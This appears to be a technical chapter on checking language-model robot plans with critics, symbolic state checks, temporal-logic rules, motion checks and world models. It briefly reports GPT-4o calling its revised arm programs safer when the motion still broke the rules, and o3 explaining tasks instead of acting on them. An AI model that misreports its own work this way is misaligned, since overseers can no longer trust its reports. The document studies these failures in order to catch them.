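Self-critique can also work well enough, as it did in Blocksworld with detailed instructions. Before changing models, the designer can try giving the current critic more time to reason. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score rose from 61 to 75, where random guessing scores 50. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick answers made almost no difference.

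Giving the critic better information may help more than switching to a different model. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 720 samples of agents' work. Gemini 3 Pro's judgments matched the human labels 92.2% of the time with a reference answer and 80.8% without one. Replacing it with the open model Qwen3.5 while keeping the reference lowered agreement by only 2.6 points. A robot facing a new task has no reference plan, but it can give its critic the command rules, the current state and the user's answers.

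Another option, if the designer can train the model, is to train it to check its own work. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training small models to check their own solutions also made them better at judging other models' solutions. This suggests that training can reduce a model's weakness as its own critic.

### A rule for choosing

The safest approach is to compare both options on the planner's own plans. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) also supports this. It found that self-checking was a useful sign of correctness on one set of science questions, but elsewhere it was unstable across models and, for some models, across wordings of the prompt.

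The designer can start with a fresh instance of the planner's model, give it the full checklist and the current state, and measure how many of the planner's wrong plans it accepts. The designer can then test the best available model from another family on the same plans, with the same prompt and information. The outside model should be the critic if it accepts clearly fewer wrong plans without rejecting many more correct ones. If the difference is small enough to be chance, the planner's model is the better choice because the setup is simpler.

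| Situation | Choice of critic |
|---|---|
| An outside model clearly catches more of the planner's errors | the outside model |
| The results are about equal | the same model, in a fresh conversation |
| Every available outside model is much weaker | the same model, with more detailed instructions or more reasoning |
| Data can't leave the robot and only one model fits on it | the same model |
| No labelled plans exist yet | an outside model of similar ability, until a test is possible |
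| A wrong plan could cause serious damage and there is time for two checks | one critic of each kind, with acceptance only if both accept |

When there are no labelled plans, an outside model's ability can be roughly tested by having it write plans for a few of the robot's tasks. Models that solve problems well also tend to judge solutions more accurately, so a model that can't plan these tasks at all is a poor candidate for critic. The critic should also come from a different line of models than the planner, not just a different company.

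An outside model used as a critic needs the complete list of commands and objects even more than the planner's own model does in that role. In Song's study, about 9% of the outside models' false objections seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool didn't exist. A critic checking robot plans could make the same mistake about a newly added command.

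Using both critics also causes more false rejections. How many more wrong plans they stop together depends on how often both miss the same ones, so the designer should count the wrong plans that both accept instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

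## Adding checks that do not depend on a language model

Ordinary software can find many of the errors in a robot plan in a fraction of a second, and it gives the same result every time. The critic model then only has to handle questions that software can't answer, such as where the user wants the soup can.

### Matching each error to a check

The table assigns each kind of error to the cheapest check that catches it reliably.

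| Error | Example | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | `place(mug)` has no location | parser | readable steps that make no sense |
| Hallucination | the plan uses a spoon that isn't there | lookup in the object and command lists | real objects used in the wrong order |
| Logical | the drawer is closed at step 2 | symbolic state check | anything the rules leave out |
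| Physical | the forearm hits a can | simulator | differences between the simulated and real objects |
| Outdated scene | someone has closed the drawer since the last scan | new scan | detection errors and later changes |
| Unclear request | the user didn't say where to put the can | language-model critic | whatever the critic overlooks |

The parser, the lookup and the state check fit into one short program. OBJECTS, START and GOAL mean the same as in the critic's prompt:

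```
errors = []
for step in plan:
    if the command or its arguments have the wrong format:
        add a syntactic error
    if a name is not in OBJECTS:
        add a hallucination error
if errors is not empty: return errors

state = START
for step in plan:
    for fact in preconditions(step):
        if fact is not in state: return step, fact, state
    remove the facts that the step makes false
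    add the facts that it makes true
if a fact in GOAL is not in state: return "goal not reached"
return "passed"
```

The lookup's accuracy depends on the object list. In household tests in *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026), about half of the steps in plans from a small model referred to an object outside the list of visible objects. The paper counts all of these as hallucinations, but a potato in a closed fridge would also be missing from such a list. A robot that has to search for things therefore needs a separate list of objects it has good reason to expect, or it will reject correct plans.

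### A state check between the plan and the robot

*SAGE* puts a state check of about 250 lines of Python between a language-model planner and a simulated household robot. The program tracks where the robot has gone, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which devices are on. Picking something up, for example, requires an empty hand, and putting something into a container requires the container to be open. If a step breaks a rule, the program blocks it and returns a specific reason. The planner then rewrites only the rest of the current sub-goal, such as fetching the potato.

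The check took 0.008 milliseconds per plan on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. In tests with four language models on 38 tasks, it blocked 206 actions. The share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once. Three other, more elaborate planning methods gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant.

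This measure favours the check, because removing impossible steps raises the share of accepted ones even if the robot gets no closer to the goal. The program has no list of goal facts, so it can't check whether a plan reaches the goal. On 305 tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface*, it slightly increased the number of executable plans for two small models, slightly reduced it for a larger one, and left the correctness of the plans unchanged.

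Tracking the state also reduced the number of model calls needed to recover from a failure. When Bui and colleagues made one action fail partway through a task, the program worked out the state at that point without calling a model. Recovery took an average of 1.18 model calls, compared with 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned the rest of the task. Every method recovered every time. All of these tests were in simulation.

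The researchers wrote the rules by hand from the simulator's list of actions. They also had a program infer rules from records of actions that succeeded or failed, and it recovered 14 of 16. A robot's own logs could provide a first draft of the rules in the same way, though collecting the failures in a simulator is safer.

### Should correctness rest on validators alone?

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models should propose plans but never make the final decision on whether a plan is correct. In their design, LLM-Modulo, a language model writes a plan and a group of critics checks it. "Hard" critics, which can be VAL or a simulator, check correctness, including preconditions, timing and resource use. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge style, such as whether people would find the robot's behaviour easy to understand. A controller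 combines the objections into one message for the model that wrote the plan, and the system returns a plan only if every hard critic accepts it.

People help write the formal model once for each kind of task and clarify the goal once for each problem. They don't correct individual plans, because that would take too much time and a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer themselves.

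Part of the argument is that language models can't verify plans. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that language models retrieve text resembling a check instead of carrying one out, in which case it wouldn't matter that checking is easier. Later results have seriously weakened this part of the argument. Self-critique with detailed instructions produced large gains in Blocksworld, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 99.1% of Blocksworld problems without any feedback.

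Even a language model critic that is right 99% of the time can't guarantee that a particular plan is correct, whereas a sound validator can guarantee that a plan is correct according to its model of the task.

However, a validator can't make the planner find a correct plan. Zhang and colleagues checked names and arguments first, then ran VAL, and finally used a program that infers a plan's likely goal. With up to five rounds of this feedback, GPT-4o's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. Another comparison in the same paper gives GPT-4o a starting rate of 53.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. In Mystery Blocksworld, the success rate rose only from 0% to 3.8%.

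The main objection to LLM-Modulo is that many household tasks have no complete formal model. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, point out that planning languages such as PDDL assume a fixed set of objects, while a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will find things nobody has listed. A language model could write the missing PDDL, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, most PDDL written by language models had valid syntax but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning. VAL would therefore often check plans against the wrong rules. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that experts correct the model's draft, which is more practical for a factory cell than for every home.

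A state check can be useful even if its rules are incomplete. Suppose the rules cover the gripper and the drawer but omit that a wet mug will damage a book. If those rules and the starting state are right, any plan the check rejects does break a precondition. A plan it accepts breaks none of the listed rules, but it could still put the wet mug on the book. It therefore makes sense to let an incomplete check veto plans but not approve them on its own.

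### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can write rules for a program to enforce instead of judging each plan itself. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1 as the planner and o3-mini as the critic. The planner chooses one action at a time, and a program blocks any action that breaks a rule and prompts the planner for another. After the run, the critic reads a record of it and adds or removes rules.

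The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. One rule from the video game Minecraft is

G(has wooden pickaxe → X(not craft wooden pickaxe)).

G means "at every moment" and X means "at the next step", so the rule stops the planner from making a second pickaxe. Some rules come from error messages, such as the one that appears when the robot tries to soak a rag before turning on the tap. Others block wasteful repetition. If the rules leave no permitted action, the critic revises them.

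On 100 simulated household tasks, the planner completed 47 alone and 72 with the rules. The critic worked only on failed tasks, for up to two iterations, so some of the gain may come from retrying those tasks. In Minecraft, where the goal was to mine a diamond, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

The program enforces the rules exactly, but a language model writes them, so they can be wrong. To limit the damage from bad rules, the system drops any rule that blocks the planner too often. This is reasonable for efficiency rules but dangerous for safety rules. If the planner repeatedly proposes putting metal in the microwave, the system could eventually drop the rule that forbids it. People should write the safety rules, and the system should keep them however often they block the planner.

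The rules can also refer only to facts the system has names for. Gokhale and colleagues found that this limitation was the most common cause of failure in the household tasks. For example, if four plates must go into four boxes, one in each, there are 24 correct arrangements, and it is hard to write a rule that covers them all by naming each plate and box.

*As You Wish* (2026), which plans missions for farm robots, represents the user's request as a formula. One language model writes the mission and another writes the formula. SPIN, a program for checking such formulas, then tests whether the mission satisfies it. The formula may misstate the request, so a person or a model from a different provider has to approve it. The method therefore relies on a language model's judgement for the formula instead of the plan. The formula is often shorter, but most users can't read it.

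### Checking the arm's motion

A list of commands doesn't show how fast the arm will move or how close its elbow will come to a can. Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, therefore check the motion itself. GPT-4o writes a program for a UR3e arm, and software turns it into a series of arm positions. Five short programs then check for:

- excessive use of the workspace;
- collisions between the gripper and objects;
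- excessive speed;
- "spearing", in which the gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point;
- gaps between parts of the arm that could trap a hand.

The speed check takes a point on each part of the arm and divides the distance it moved by the time between two recorded positions:

*v* = ‖*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁‖ / Δ*t*.

If a point moves 6 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 metres per second. That is above the recommended limit of 1 metre per second, so the program issues a warning and suggests slowing down.

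To test whether the separate programs were necessary, Kim and colleagues put the same rules into GPT-4o's prompt and had it check its own output. Over three tasks, the average quality score was 6.3 out of 10 with the rules in the prompt and 7.7 with the separate checks. GPT-4o often described its revised programs as safer when the resulting motion still broke the rules. The comparison is weakened, though, because the separate checks led to five attempts per task instead of about two, and the score was based on the same five checks.

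In a study with 18 people, those who had the checks wrote programs that scored significantly higher on two of three tasks. The fixes weren't always good. One participant described the robot getting stuck trying not to hit an object when it could have moved over it. A check can only lead to a repair if the planner has a command that fixes the problem. Neither version of the system removed the gaps that could trap a hand, partly because GPT-4o had too few commands for changing the arm's path.

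### Predicting the result with a trained network

A conventional simulator needs a model of each object's shape, and the one in *MultiTalk* assumes a known set of objects. *Verify2Act* replaces the simulator with a world model, a trained network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. GPT-4o proposes three plans, and the world model predicts the result of every step as a grid of numbers describing parts of the image. One part of the critic scores how well consecutive predictions fit together, and another estimates the probability that the final scene meets the goal. The training data came from 20,000 simulated episodes.

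In Eze and Crick's tests on a real arm, the full system raised the success rate from 53.3% with GPT-4o alone to 83.3%, and the share of correct plans from 93.3% to 100%. GPT-4o alone wrote only four wrong plans in 60 episodes, so avoiding them can explain at most four of the 18 additional successes. The rest came from fewer failed grasps and placements, even though every method used the same movement skills. The full system may have chosen plans that were easier to carry out, or this part of the improvement may be due to chance.

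A separate ranking test is better evidence that the predictions are useful. Given all the valid plans for 42 real scenes, the system ranked a correct one first in 97.6% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. That result used scenes that software had redrawn in the style of the training images. With the raw camera images, the figure was 71.4%.

The system made a larger difference in a simulated, cluttered assembly task, where GPT-4o alone succeeded in only 17% of episodes and the full system in 58%. But 38% of the plans that the critic accepted in that task failed. A trained network is not a sound validator, and it needs the same tests for false acceptance as a language-model critic. The full system is also slow, taking 24 seconds per planning call on the real arm, compared with 3.4 seconds for GPT-4o alone.

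### What remains for the language-model critic

These checks leave the critic to handle unclear instructions, unstated user preferences, gaps in common sense and rules nobody has formalised. For example, it has to check that a plan for "prep the veggies" includes slicing both the onion and the pepper, and that the robot doesn't use a knife right next to a person.

*PerceptTwin* shows how other software can make this job easier. It builds a simulation from the robot's own scan of a room, and a language model selects which actions apply to each object. Fixed rules check the preconditions of those actions. A GPT-5 judge then receives the user's request and a list of what changed in the simulation, so it doesn't have to track the state through the plan, a step where many language-model critics make mistakes. In one case the judge flagged that the pepper was on top of the cooler instead of inside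 it, and in another that a knife had been in use within about 0.75 metres of a person.

Gauthier and colleagues tested five tasks, each with five runs per planner. After up to five rounds of feedback, the success rate rose from 24% to 88% with GPT-5 as the planner, from 8% to 48% with GPT-5 Mini and from 0% to 12% with GPT-5 Nano. These gains combine the effects of the precondition rules and the judge. The judge also twice rejected a tower of blocks for not standing inside a box, which was not a requirement.

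The state check can also filter out the critic's false objections, but only those about facts the check covers. If it does not cover temperature, for example, an objection that the mug is too hot to hold should still reach the planner or the user.

### Checking the scene again and recognising the end

All the checks before execution assume that the scene is as described. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning model o3 controlled a mobile robot with an arm and sometimes put objects on a table without checking for free space. A new scan would help, but scanning also has preconditions. This robot couldn't scan a table while carrying a full box, because turning the arm would have tipped out the contents, so it had to scan the destination before fetching the box. Scans should therefore be included in the plan as actions, so that the state check can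 test their preconditions too.

The same system runs a critic after the planner stops. The researchers added it because o3 sometimes explained how to do a task without moving the robot. The critic, o4-mini, reads the user's request and the execution log, which includes the actions, their results and the recorded states. If the robot hasn't made a real attempt, the critic can tell the planner to continue. If the task is impossible, repeated attempts have failed or the next step needs the user's consent, the planner may stop and report the problem.

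Lima and colleagues did not measure how often this critic was right. The idea is still sensible, because a log is better evidence than the planner's claim to have finished. The log can also be wrong, for example if it records a successful placement after the object has fallen over. When a camera can confirm the goal, such as the multimeter being in the box, the system should use a new scan to decide whether the robot has finished, and the critic can judge the goals that a camera can't confirm.

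### A recommended order

The best order depends on how long each check takes and how often it rejects a plan. Suppose check A takes *c*_A seconds and rejects a share *r*_A of plans, check B takes *c*_B seconds and rejects a share *r*_B, and their verdicts are independent. If B runs only on plans that pass A, the average time is *c*_A + (1 − *r*_A)*c*_B. Comparing this with the opposite order shows that A should go first if

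*c*_A / *r*_A < *c*_B / *r*_B.

A state check that takes almost no time should therefore run before a critic that takes five seconds, even if it rejects few plans. For most robots, a reasonable order is:

| Order | Check | Reason for its position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan the scene | every later check relies on the object list and starting state |
| 2 | Parser and lookup | they take almost no time, and later checks can't use unreadable steps |
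| 3 | State check and simple limits, such as the table edges | they catch logical errors before a slow model call |
| 4 | Language-model critic | a question to the user may change the whole plan, so it should come before a long simulation |
| 5 | Simulator and motion checks | they are often slow, and only plans that may reach the robot need them |
| 6 | New scan before moving and at important steps | the scene may have changed during planning |
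| 7 | Completion check | the evidence exists only after the robot has acted |

Either the critic or the simulator can run first. If the critic takes five seconds and rejects 20% of plans, its ratio of time to rejection rate is 25. A simulator that rejects 25% of plans should run second if it takes ten seconds (a ratio of 40), but first if it takes two seconds (a ratio of 8). Running the simulator first is also better if it can give the critic a list of what the plan changed, as in *PerceptTwin*.
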